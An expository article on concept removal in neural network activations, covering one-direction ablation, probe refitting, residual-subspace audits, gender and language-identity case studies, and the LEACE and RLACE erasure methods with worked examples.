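# Residual subspace audits and the limits of one-direction ablation

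## What does it mean to remove a concept from a model's activations?

One-direction ablation is a test from interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. A researcher picks a concept, such as the language of a text or the gender of the person it describes, and finds a direction in the network's internal numbers that tracks it. The researcher then deletes that direction while the model runs and observes what changes. The test takes little compute, but its results are easy to over-interpret because deleting the direction does not necessarily delete the concept.

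Researchers remove concepts from a model's activations for two main reasons. The first is fairness, which motivated *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020). A system that helps decide on hiring or loans should not condition on an applicant's race, gender or age. The second is explanation. If a model loses an ability once a concept is removed, the ability presumably depended on that concept. Both uses require the concept to be actually gone, and checking that means examining the part of the activations that the deletion did not touch. "Residual subspace audit" is a descriptive label for a set of such checks, not the name of a standard protocol.

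### Activations, probes and directions

A language model cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for each token position, called an activation. An activation with d numbers is a vector h with d coordinates, or equivalently a point in d-dimensional space. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) used models with 128, 768 and 1,024 coordinates per activation, which is small by current standards.

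Most current language models are transformers, and researchers usually take a transformer's activations from its residual stream. Each layer contains an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, which transforms each position separately. Both take the stream as input and add their output to it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the stream at any layer as the sum of the model's initial encoding of the input and everything the attention modules and perceptrons have added so far. The word "residual" in the stream's name does not refer to what remains after an ablation.

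The survey defines a concept broadly, as a distinct and reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, whether or not people have a word for it. Tests require a narrower definition, in which a concept is a property of the input that comes with labels. One example is parity, which is whether the number of ones so far in a string of zeros and ones is odd or even. Parity is convenient because the correct label is always known, so the researcher can check any guess against it.

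A linear probe makes such guesses from the activation alone. For a yes-or-no concept, it uses a weight vector w and a constant b to compute the score w·h + b, where the dot product w·h multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. A positive score means yes, and a negative score means no. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples. If the probe then does well on new examples, a linear rule can read the concept from the activation. The model may not rely on the concept, though, because an activation can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, as Barez and colleagues point out.

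A direction is a vector u of length one. The component of an activation h along u is the dot product h·u, which measures how far h extends in that direction. Much work in the field assumes that a concept corresponds to one such direction, so that the component measures how strongly the concept is present. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and the survey treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and has a fair number of known counterexamples. For instance, Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction mediated refusal in each of 13 chat models, while Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) found several geometrically distinct refusal directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*.

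A direction need not line up with any single coordinate. In theory, the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that this is false in practice and tentatively attributes it to Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. The algebra of ablation is the same whether or not the coordinates have special meaning.

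A subspace is the set of all vectors you can build by scaling and adding a given set of directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two directions that don't lie on the same line give a plane. The subspace's orthogonal complement contains every vector at right angles to all of those directions. On a sheet of paper with a horizontal and a vertical axis, the orthogonal complement of the horizontal axis is the vertical one. Deleting the horizontal direction moves every point sideways onto the vertical axis. Points that differed only in horizontal position become identical, while any differences in height stay the same.

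### The ablation formula

In symbols, one-direction ablation replaces h by

h' = h − (h·u)u.

The formula subtracts the activation's component along u. This makes h'·u zero for every input and leaves the part of the activation perpendicular to u unchanged.

In a two-coordinate example, a French sentence has the activation h = (2, 1) and an English one has (−2, −1). A probe has learned the weights u = (0.6, 0.8), which have length one, and a constant of zero. It scores the French sentence 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 and the English one −2. Ablating u subtracts 2u = (1.2, 1.6) from the French activation, leaving (0.8, −0.6), and turns the English activation into (−0.8, 0.6). The old probe now scores both sentences zero, but their activations still differ, and a new probe with weights (0.8, −0.6) would score them 1 and −1.

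Deleting k directions at once takes a matrix U whose k columns are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The formula becomes

h' = (I − UUᵀ)h,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector as it is. Uᵀh lists the k components, and multiplying by U turns the list back into a vector to subtract. The right angles matter. If two columns overlapped, the formula would subtract the shared part twice, so a researcher with overlapping directions first replaces them by perpendicular ones that span the same subspace. If the French activation had a third coordinate and read (2, 1, 5), deleting (0.6, 0.8, 0) together with (0, 0, 1) would leave (0.8, −0.6, 0).

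The k-direction version is needed when a concept has more than two values, because a linear probe for K classes can separate them along up to K − 1 directions. It is also useful when deleting one direction is not enough. Ravfogel and colleagues collect directions by training a probe, deleting what it found, and repeating the process on what remains. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP), where the nullspace of a probe is the set of vectors that its weights map to zero.

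Anything that survives this kind of ablation lies in the residual subspace, the orthogonal complement of the deleted directions. If an activation has 768 coordinates and one direction is deleted, the residual subspace has 767 dimensions. The ablation therefore leaves most of the space unchanged, but the dimension count doesn't measure how much of a concept remains there.

The vector u in the formula is usually either the weight vector of a trained probe, divided by its length, or the mean-difference direction. The mean-difference direction is the difference between the average activation of all French sentences and that of all English sentences, scaled to length one.

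Removing a concept also requires choosing where in the model to intervene. Later layers add to the residual stream, so they can restore a component that was deleted at an earlier layer. For this reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of divergent response modes in language models, took a direction from layer 40 of a model and projected it out at all 80 layers.

### Three claims that sound alike

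"The concept has been removed" can mean at least three things, and the evidence for one does not carry over to the others.

The weakest claim is that a fixed probe stops working. When u is that probe's own weight vector w, no experiment is needed to show this, because w·h' is zero for every input, so the score is always b and the probe always gives the same answer. Measuring the drop in accuracy confirms little more than that the code runs correctly. When u is a mean-difference direction, the claim does need an experiment, because w and u may point in different directions and the probe can keep part of its signal.

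The claim that no probe of a given kind can recover the concept is much stronger. Testing it requires training a new probe on the ablated activations and scoring it on examples it has not seen. A new probe that succeeds refutes the claim, but a failure is weaker evidence for it, since the probe may just have had too little data or poor training. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that after a single projection, new classifiers can often still recover the property at better than chance. For linear probes, the exact condition to aim for is linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor does better than a constant guess. The claim should specify the kind of probe, because a result about linear probes does not show whether nonlinear ones can recover the concept.

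Removing a concept can also mean that the model's behaviour no longer depends on it. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on a method for erasing concepts, acknowledges that what it means for a model to "use" a concept is often vague and varies with the application. It does link use to readability. If no predictor in some family can predict the concept better than a constant guess, the model cannot use the concept either, provided that the family is expressive enough relative to the model. This condition is hard to meet because the later layers of a transformer are far from linear.

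Showing that an edit changes behaviour requires running the model with the edited activations. It also requires a control, because any edit may do some damage. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) compared each deletion with the deletion of the same number of random directions. They concluded that a deletion had removed something important to the task only if the random deletion did less harm.

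*From Behavior to Mechanism* also used a random-direction control in its layer-40 experiment on a behaviour it calls derailing. The paper fitted the direction on 50 items, tested it on 50 others, and then swapped the halves. Ablation cut the number of derailed responses from 21 to 9 in one half and from 23 to 5 in the other. The random direction changed the wording of most responses but left the behaviour in place. This is decent evidence that the fitted direction contributes to derailing, but the 9 and 5 responses that still derailed suggest that something else might too.

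### Two ways for an ablation to fail

Researchers who report that an ablation "failed" may mean that a newly trained probe can still find the concept, or that the model's behaviour did not change. Either can occur without the other, because readability is a property of the activations, while behaviour depends on how later layers use them.

If deleting one direction from a layer's activations does not change the model's behaviour, we cannot conclude that the concept was absent from the layer, that it was present but unused, or that the deleted direction contained all of it.

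Elazar and colleagues write that when removing a property has little or no influence on a task, one can argue that the property is not a significant factor in how the model solves it. They remove a property by running INLP until the last probe scores within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. In BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, a probe could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common label. They deleted 36 directions to remove this information, and word-prediction accuracy, tested with the target words visible, went from 94.00% to 94.21%. Their inference is at least reasonable in this case, because they had first made the property unreadable to the probes they trained. People who ablate only one direction often draw the same conclusion without first making the property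 unreadable to probes.

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets and probed for nesting depth, the number of brackets open at a given point. On their harder variants, the probe's predictions correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. Deleting the depth directions did not reduce the model's accuracy, and they concluded that the model encodes depth but does not use it for prediction. The deletion alone cannot establish this, since depth may also sit in directions that the probe did not pick. They may well be right, and they have separate evidence about which attention links the model relies on. Blocking the link from a closing bracket to its matching opener lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered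 it by about 1. But their further tests on the attention module suggest that the directions they decoded do help to compute where attention goes.

Jiang gives a two-coordinate example in which behaviour after ablation does not show whether a concept has been removed. Let y be a yes-or-no concept that the activation holds twice, h = (y, y). A probe finds the first coordinate, and ablation turns the activation into (0, y). If the later layers use only the second coordinate, behaviour does not change, even though the model was using the concept and a full copy of it remains. If they use only the first, task accuracy collapses, which looks like a successful removal, but the second coordinate still holds a full copy.

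## Why does a concept often stay readable after one direction is deleted?

A concept can stay readable because the activation encodes it in more than one place and the deletion removes only one copy, as in Jiang's example h = (y, y). A frozen probe, trained before the deletion and reused after it, then fails, but a refitted probe, trained from scratch on the edited activations, reads y from the remaining copy.

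Task accuracy can't replace the refitted probe. Suppose an activation holds the concept only once, as h = (y, n), where n is noise unrelated to y. Deleting the first coordinate leaves (0, n), which contains no information about y. The effect on task accuracy still depends on whether the later layers need that coordinate.

| Activation before deletion | Do later layers need the first coordinate? | Task accuracy after deletion | Refitted probe |
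|---|---|---|---|
| (y, y) | Yes | Collapses | Reads y |
| (y, y) | No | Unchanged | Reads y |
| (y, n) | Yes | Collapses | At chance |
| (y, n) | No | Unchanged | At chance |

Accuracy collapses in two of the cases and holds in the other two, and y survives in one of each. A collapse shows that the later layers depended on the deleted coordinate, but the refitted probe is needed to tell whether the concept is still there. A later layer can also use both coordinates. If y is +1 or −1 and the layer adds the coordinates and checks the sign, deleting one changes the sum from 2y to y and the answer stays correct. Trained models often resemble the (y, y) case. After one deletion, 58 of Jiang's 60 refitted probes came within 0.02 of their original accuracy.

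The example assumes that the first probe used only the first coordinate. A probe with equal weights on both would point along (1, 1), and deleting that direction would remove both copies at once. In real activations, the copies usually differ in scale and noise, and training picks weights that separate the examples well, even if their direction doesn't contain the whole difference between them. The French and English activations in the earlier example differed by (4, 2), a gap of about 4.5, while the probe's direction was (0.6, 0.8), so ablation only cut the gap to 2. A refitted probe can make up for a smaller gap with larger weights if the noise along the remaining gap is also small.

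A concept usually stays readable because the model also represents other properties of the input that correlate with it, rather than because the model stores literal copies of the concept. For example, French text has its own function words, accents and word order, so a model that represents any of these also indirectly represents that the text is French. Deleting one direction doesn't remove the information about these properties that is encoded in other directions.

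### Gender in word embeddings

Researchers ran into this problem with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues studied 300-dimensional embeddings trained on Google News articles. In such embeddings, the vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", which makes them good at analogies, but it also roughly equals "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

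To find a gender direction, "Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?" took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and computed the difference between the vectors in each pair. Because the ten differences were not parallel, the paper used their first principal component, the direction along which they varied most. This direction accounted for most of the variation. The paper then deleted it from the vector of every word that is not gendered by definition and rescaled those vectors to length one. It also adjusted the gendered pairs so that a neutral word such as "babysit" ended up equally far from "grandmother" and "grandfather".

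This worked well by the measures they used. Crowd workers judged 19% of the embedding's top 150 she–he analogies to be stereotyped before the edit, and 6% after it. The original embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse", and the edited one completed it with "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality barely changed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recognized that gender could also affect the similarity of two neutral words. In the original embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", presumably because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. They called this indirect bias and measured it by how much the similarity of two words changes after deleting the gender direction. By this measure, gender accounted for 67% of the association between "receptionist" and "softball". But the measure only captures gender's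 effect along the deleted direction. If gender also shapes the other 299 dimensions, its effect there counts as ordinary similarity. They acknowledged that they had no ground truth for indirect bias, and they reported examples of improvement rather than measurements.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, looked for gender in the edited vectors. They started from the observation that most pairs of words stay about as similar as they were before the deletion. This is plausible because, in the 2016 work, the average absolute cosine between 327 occupation words and the gender direction was only 0.08. A vector of length one with that cosine loses 0.08², or 0.64%, of its squared length in the deletion. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

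Their clustering test used the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words, measured by each original vector's component along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". An algorithm without access to these labels sorted the edited vectors into two groups, which matched the labels for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before the edit.

They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It predicted the original bias with 88.88% accuracy from the edited vectors and 98.25% from the unedited ones. Results were similar for an embedding by Zhao and colleagues (2018), who trained the vectors from scratch to concentrate gender in one coordinate that users could then drop. For that embedding, clustering reached 85.6% accuracy and the classifier reached 96.53%.

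The labels in these tests come from the component that the edit removed. That is a problem if the aim is to measure social bias, but it suits a test of redundancy, which has to show that the remaining dimensions predict the missing one. The percentages come from the most strongly biased words, so they probably overstate how well one could classify a typical word.

The classifier was also nonlinear, so a linear probe might not have succeeded. Ravfogel and colleagues tested linear classifiers on another set of embeddings. Before any deletion, a linear classifier told male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After they deleted ten directions, one for each of the ten word pairs from 2016, a new linear classifier still scored 80.7%. Deleting ten directions that INLP had learned from the data lowered the score to 54.4%, and 35 rounds of INLP lowered it to 49.3%, about chance. They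 concluded that gender spans dozens to hundreds of directions, many of them hard for a person to think of in advance.

### Language identity in four models

The same issue arises in multilingual language models. In *When Less Language is More*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) proposed that the language-specific part of an activation interferes with reasoning. They averaged a model's activations for each of eleven languages, found the main directions along which the averages differ, and weakened those directions in the middle layers. They reported higher accuracy across ten open models. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on MGSM, a set of grade-school maths problems in eleven languages, rose from 69.82% to 70.76%.

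They showed two-dimensional plots in which the languages moved closer together, as evidence that the deleted part carried information about language. They also found that stronger deletion made the model answer in English more often. Both observations suggest that the deletion affected language, but a new probe might still have identified the language from the thousands of dimensions that the plots leave out. *It's not Greek to mBERT* (2020), an earlier paper that used INLP on a multilingual version of BERT, described the result as language-neutral only to the extent that language identity occupies a linear subspace and INLP finds it.

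Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran the missing test on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built their subspaces from the activation at the last token of each prompt, using 7,500 competition maths problems in English and machine translations into ten other languages. They then tested the subspaces on MGSM's 250 problems, which professionals had translated into the same languages.

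They built the language subspace in two ways. The first followed Zhao and colleagues and used the average activation for each language, as Xie and colleagues had in *Discovering Low-rank Subspaces for Language-agnostic Multilingual Representations* (2022). Eleven averages can differ along at most ten directions, so this subspace has at most ten dimensions. The second used paired translations. For each problem, they subtracted the average of its eleven versions from each version, scaled the differences to equal length, and took their principal components, which can yield more than ten directions.

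Before deleting anything, they measured how much of the change from one language to another these subspaces contained. If v is the difference between a problem's activations in two languages, and the columns of U are the subspace's directions, the share is

‖Uᵀv‖² / ‖v‖².

The directions contained the smallest share of the difference in the middle layers. At the lowest point for each model on MGSM, ten directions from the language averages contained 24.0–44.8% of the difference, and ten from paired translations contained 29.6–46.2%. Adding directions raised the share slowly. At one layer of Qwen2.5-7B, going from 10 to 100 directions raised it from 47.9% to 74.0% on held-out competition problems, which still left about a quarter of the difference outside those directions. Translation also changes wording and tokens, so the difference may not all be language identity.

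Punglia and colleagues then trained linear probes to tell the eleven languages apart, using 200 MGSM problems at a time and testing on the other 50. They kept all translations of a problem on the same side of the split, so no probe was tested on a translation of a problem from its training set. Without any deletion, the probes were 100% accurate, and with shuffled labels they scored about 9%.

The table gives the accuracy of the frozen probes at one middle layer of each model after deleting ten directions. The last two columns are controls. "Unlabelled components" are the directions in which the activations vary most, found without language labels.

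| Model | Language averages | Paired translations | Unlabelled components | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7% | 44.1% | 36.4% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.3% | 29.6% | 18.6% | 100% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7% | 49.4% | 29.1% | 100% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6% | 92.5% | 99.2% | 100% |

Refitted probes scored 100% to three decimal places in all of these cases, and never below 99.7% across all the layers, numbers of directions and deletion strengths the team tried. The deletion had therefore removed almost none of the language information that a linear probe needed. Someone who looked only at the frozen probes would have concluded that it removed most of the language information from three of the models.

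The controls show that the frozen probe is also a poor guide to which directions carry language. Deleting ten random directions did not hurt the probe, so the drop depends on which directions are deleted. But in Qwen3-8B and GLM-Z1-9B, deleting the unlabelled components hurt it more than deleting either language subspace. A likely reason is that the eleven-way probe picks the highest-scoring language, and deleting a direction along which activations vary a lot can change the scores by large and unequal amounts. This can change which language scores highest even if the activations remain easy to separate.

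The frozen probe for R1-Distill-7B scored 92.5% after ten paired-translation directions were deleted and 99.5% after a hundred were deleted. Deleting more directions cannot have restored language information, so a frozen probe's accuracy does not measure how much information is left.

Deleting all ten directions along which the language averages differ makes those averages coincide on the problems used to compute them, so a linear probe should have little left to use on that data. But Punglia and colleagues computed the averages on competition problems and trained their probes on MGSM, where the averages can differ along other directions. Some of what survived is therefore probably due to the change of dataset. This is still a practical problem for the method, since people who build a language subspace generally want to apply it to new text.

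The team also tried deleting only part of each component, using

h' = h − λUUᵀh

with λ between 0 and 1. Full deletion corresponds to λ = 1. For any smaller value, the edit multiplies the components inside the subspace by 1 − λ, and a probe can undo this by dividing its weights on them by the same number. With λ = 0.3, for example, 70% of each component remains. A partial deletion like this can ruin a frozen probe or change how a model behaves, but it destroys no information in the activation.

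### What the edits did to the answers

Punglia and colleagues then tried 37 versions of the edit while Qwen2.5-7B solved MGSM problems. Their standard setting weakened the language components by 30% in layers 10–19 and strengthened them by 30% in layers 20–27, on the theory that language hinders reasoning in the middle of the model and is needed again near the output. They recorded accuracy, fidelity (the share of responses in the language of the problem), and joint accuracy (the share of responses that were both correct and in that language).

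| Edit | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Ten directions, half the standard dose | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| One direction, standard dose | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The ten-direction edit gave the highest accuracy of the 37 edits, but roughly a fifth of its responses were no longer in the right language, and joint accuracy fell by almost nine points. The one-direction edit raised joint accuracy by 1.60 points, the largest gain of any edit. Only three of the 37 edits improved joint accuracy, and the team chose and scored this one on the same benchmark, so the gain needs confirmation on new problems. A limit of 512 tokens per response also cut off 78.8% of the unedited model's answers in Telugu and 36.8% in Bengali.

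Both edits in the table were partial deletions, so neither could by itself erase language from a layer's activations. The ten-direction edit made the model switch languages much more often even though language information remained, so more frequent switching doesn't prove that an edit has removed that information.

An easier working language may explain much of the accuracy gain from the most accurate edit, so the gain doesn't establish that the edit freed the model's reasoning from language either. Without editing the activations, the team kept each question in its original language but gave the worked examples and the answer cue in English or Chinese. On the nine other languages, using English raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by 1.78 points and lowered fidelity by 64.71 points, while using Chinese raised accuracy by 3.42 points and lowered fidelity by 95.45 points.

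With GLM-Z1-9B, the team kept the English examples and told the model to answer in the original language. Accuracy rose from 70.76% to 74.62%, and fidelity from 94.53% to 97.02%. These results do not overturn those of Zhao and colleagues, who tuned the edit separately for each language and improved both accuracy and fidelity for Qwen2.5-7B.

### A concept that one direction did remove

Not every concept is this redundant. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) examines the information that determines whether a word takes "a" or "an". The study trained a linear classifier on token embeddings, the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer, and deleted the classifier's direction. In all three models tested, a second linear classifier did no better than chance on what remained, and a small nonlinear network stayed near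 chance.

The paper concludes that the feature occupies a single dimension of the embedding space. This is slightly stronger than the test supports, since a new probe can also fail for lack of data, but the result still differs sharply from the one for language identity. The concept is much narrower than language identity, and the test was run on embeddings, before any layer could write further traces of the concept into the residual stream.

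## Which single direction would remove everything a linear probe can read?

For a concept with two values, deleting one direction is always enough to stop every linear probe from reading the concept on the data at hand, provided that direction is the difference between the two classes' average activations. A trained probe usually points in a different direction. Jiang deleted the probe's direction, which helps explain why the refitted probes recovered so easily.

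The proof in *LEACE* uses only averages and covariances, so it applies to any labelled vectors, whether or not a neural network produced them.

### Why equal averages defeat a linear probe

Let X be the activation for a randomly chosen input and let Z be its label, 1 for French and 0 for English. Let p be the share of French inputs, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations for French and English inputs. Their difference is δ = μ₁ − μ₀.

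For linear guardedness, a linear predictor of Z beats the best constant guess if its expected loss is lower under at least one convex loss. A loss measures how bad a prediction is. It is convex if averaging several predictions never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Researchers normally train linear probes with convex losses.

According to the theorem, the activations linearly guard the concept exactly when the class means are equal. Equivalently, every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages.

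The equivalence of these two conditions takes one line. Because Z is either 1 or 0, the average of XZ is pμ₁. The average of X is pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀, and the average of Z is p. Therefore

Cov(X, Z) = pμ₁ − p(pμ₁ + (1 − p)μ₀) = p(1 − p)δ.

Both classes occur, so p(1 − p) is positive, and the covariance is zero exactly when δ is zero.

If the class means are equal, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. A linear predictor gives each input x a score w·x + b. Because the loss is convex, replacing each input's score with the average score for its language cannot raise the expected loss. The average scores are w·μ₁ + b for French and w·μ₀ + b for English, which are equal because μ₁ = μ₀. The replacement is therefore a constant guess that does at least as well as the original predictor.

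For the converse, suppose the means differ. We need only one convex loss for which some linear predictor beats the best constant, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, is one. The best constant under cross-entropy assigns every input the probability p. At that constant, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights w is the average of (p − Z)X, which equals −Cov(X, Z). Because the means differ, this covariance is not zero, so moving the weights a small step in the direction of Cov(X, Z) gives a linear predictor with lower loss than the constant.

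### Which deletions satisfy the condition

Suppose an edit turns each activation x into Px + b, where P is a matrix and b a fixed vector. Adding b does not affect covariances, and multiplying by P multiplies them by P. Let Σ_XZ be the matrix that holds the covariance of each coordinate with each class label. The edited activations linearly guard the concept if and only if

PΣ_XZ = 0.

With two classes, this reduces to Pδ = 0. One-direction ablation along a unit vector u turns δ into δ − (δ·u)u, which is zero only if u is parallel to δ. So deleting the mean-difference direction closes the gap between the class means, while deleting any other single direction leaves a gap that some linear probe can use. In the earlier example with the French activation (2, 1) and the English one (−2, −1), deleting the probe's direction left a gap of 2. Deleting the direction of (2, 1) would have sent both activations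 to (0, 0).

With K classes, Σ_XZ has one column per class, proportional to the difference between that class's mean and the overall mean. The overall mean is a weighted average of the class means, so the columns add up to zero and at most K − 1 of them are independent. Deleting K − 1 directions is therefore always enough, and fewer are enough if the class means line up. For example, three classes whose means lie on a straight line need only one deletion.

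### Why a good probe points elsewhere

Fitting a probe means searching for a direction in which the classes overlap little. This overlap depends on the spread of each class as well as the gap between the means, but the condition Pδ = 0 involves only the means.

Suppose two equally common classes have activations with two coordinates, which are independent and normally distributed within each class. In coordinate 1, the class means are 2 apart and the standard deviation within each class is 1. In coordinate 2, the means are 20 apart and the standard deviation is 10. The means are two standard deviations apart in both cases, so the coordinates are equally informative, and a threshold halfway between the means classifies 84% of examples correctly using either coordinate alone.

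The best linear probe combines the two coordinates, weighting each by its gap divided by its variance. The weights are 2/1 = 2 and 20/100 = 0.2, which are proportional to (10, 1). Along this direction the gap is 10 × 2 + 1 × 20 = 40 and the standard deviation is √(100 × 1 + 1 × 100) ≈ 14.1. Half the gap is 1.41 standard deviations, so the probe is right about 92% of the time.

Deleting the probe's direction leaves only the perpendicular line, which runs along (1, −10). Along that line, the class means differ by 1 × 2 − 10 × 20 = −198, and the standard deviation is about 100. Half the gap is 0.99 standard deviations, so a refitted probe still scores about 84%.

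The mean difference is (2, 20), which is proportional to (1, 10). Deleting that direction leaves the line along (10, −1), where the gap between the class means is 10 × 2 − 1 × 20 = 0. The two classes now have identical distributions, so no probe can do better than 50% accuracy.

In this example, the probe's direction and the mean difference are about 79 degrees apart. The probe puts most of its weight on coordinate 1 because the numbers there are small and need scaling up. Most of the distance between the class means lies in coordinate 2, so deleting the probe's direction only shortens that distance from 20.1 to 19.7. The calculation uses the exact distributions, so these results are not due to limited data.

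The two directions sometimes coincide. For example, if the activations vary equally in all directions, favouring one coordinate over another would not improve the probe, so it points along the mean difference.

### The smallest edit that works

Deleting the mean difference satisfies the theorem's condition, but so do many other edits. *LEACE* looks for the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance between the original and edited activations.

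For two classes, we can derive it one coordinate at a time. Let μ be the overall mean, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations, which lists the covariance of every pair of coordinates. From coordinate i, the edit subtracts some linear score q·(x − μ). For the class means to coincide afterwards, the average score must differ between the classes by exactly the gap in that coordinate, so q·δ = δᵢ. Many weight vectors q meet this requirement. The smallest edit uses the one whose score varies least, which means minimising qᵀΣq. At the minimum, Σq is proportional to δ, and scaling it to meet the requirement gives

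q = δᵢ Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

Only the factor δᵢ changes from one coordinate to the next. All the coordinates therefore share a single score, and the whole edit is

x' = x − s(x)δ, with s(x) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The vector Σ⁻¹δ is the direction of the best least-squares probe, which in the Gaussian example is also the best classifier. So the LEACE edit measures each activation along the probe's direction and then subtracts along the mean difference, whereas one-direction ablation uses the same direction for both steps.

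In the example, the score is s(x) = 0.25x₁ + 0.025x₂. The class mean (1, 10) has a score of 0.5, so the edit subtracts 0.5 × (2, 20) = (1, 10) and moves the mean to the origin. It also moves the other class mean, (−1, −10), to the origin.

| Edit | Accuracy of a new linear probe | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0 |
| Delete the probe's direction | 84% | 5.9 |
| Delete the mean difference | 50% | 200.0 |
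| LEACE | 50% | 151.5 |

Deleting the probe's direction barely changes the activations because they vary little along it. This small change makes the edit look precise, but it also leaves most of the gap in place.

The LEACE edit is an oblique projection. It is a projection because applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once, and it is oblique because it moves points along δ onto a line or plane that need not be perpendicular to δ. An oblique projection can be a smaller edit than an orthogonal one. An orthogonal projection moves each point to the nearest point of a given subspace, but the theorem fixes only what the edit must delete, not which subspace the points end up in.

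*LEACE* illustrates this with an activation whose first coordinate, x₁, is +1 or −1 at random, independently of the concept z, which is also +1 or −1. The second coordinate is x₁ + z. The best orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero, which removes both z and x₁ from it and gives an average squared change of 2. The LEACE edit replaces the second coordinate with x₁, which removes only z and gives an average squared change of 1.

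A drawback of oblique projection is that it can make a vector longer, which orthogonal projection never does. In the Gaussian example, the LEACE edit turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −5).

For more than two classes, the procedure first whitens the activations, which means rescaling them so that they have equal variance in every direction. It then finds the directions that covary with the labels, converts the activation's component along them back to the original scale, and subtracts it from the original activation. *LEACE* proves that this edit is also the smallest under every other squared distance that comes from an inner product, so weighting the coordinates differently does not change it.

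### Getting from a probe to the direction to delete

If a probe has weights v = Σ⁻¹δ, then Σv = δ, so multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix gives the direction to delete. In the Gaussian example, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 10) and (10, 200), and multiplying it by (10, 1) gives (30, 300), which is parallel to the mean difference. Someone with a trained probe but no labelled examples could use this shortcut by estimating Σ from unlabelled activations. The shortcut is exact for a least-squares probe and approximate for probes trained with another loss or with a penalty on large weights.

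The rule also covers concepts that take a continuous range of values. If a feature is exactly linear in the activation, f(x) = v·x + c, then after Σv is deleted, every linear score weights the original activation by some vector w perpendicular to Σv. The score's covariance with the feature is wᵀΣv = 0, so no remaining linear score correlates with the feature, however many directions did before the deletion. If the activations are also jointly Gaussian, zero correlation implies independence, and even a nonlinear probe cannot recover any information about the feature from what remains. Real activations need not be Gaussian, so this stronger conclusion may not hold for them.

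*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) makes the same distinction. It proves that for linear regression, the direction to delete is the covariance between the inputs and the target, whereas the best regressor points along that covariance multiplied by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix. INLP, which deletes one probe's direction after another, therefore generally starts with the wrong direction. It will eventually destroy the ability to predict the target, but it may delete far more directions than necessary.

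### Tests on gender

Ravfogel and colleagues also developed a method for classification, where they had no exact formula, called relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE). It sets up a game in which one player chooses a linear classifier's weights to minimize its loss, while the other chooses k directions to delete to maximize that loss. Unlike INLP, which fits a classifier and then deletes the direction it finds, RLACE chooses directions by taking into account how the classifier's weights could be refitted after the deletion.

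The set of exact projections is awkward to search because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore searches a larger set that includes these averages. It alternates between small improvements to the classifier and small changes to the deletion, and ends up close to an exact projection.

"Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" reports a test of RLACE on word embeddings, using the male-biased and female-biased words from the 2020 INLP work. After RLACE deleted one direction, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to almost 50%. INLP did not reach that level after deleting 20 directions. Deleting up to ten principal components of the differences between gendered word pairs, as Bolukbasi and colleagues had proposed, did not significantly affect the classifier.

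They then encoded short biographies with BERT and tried to remove the subject's gender from the encodings. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.52% of the time.

| Deletion | Accuracy at predicting gender |
|---|---|
| None | 99.32% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 98.98% |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21% |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.48% |

Both deletions removed one direction from the same activations, so the choice of direction accounts for the difference of more than 46 points. RLACE also only slightly reduced accuracy at predicting a person's profession from their biography, from 79.14% to 78.86%.

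*LEACE* ran a similar comparison on BERT's encodings of these biographies. Its formula brought gender prediction exactly to chance by removing one direction, and took about a hundredth of RLACE's computing time. RLACE came close to chance, but INLP did not reach it with a small edit.

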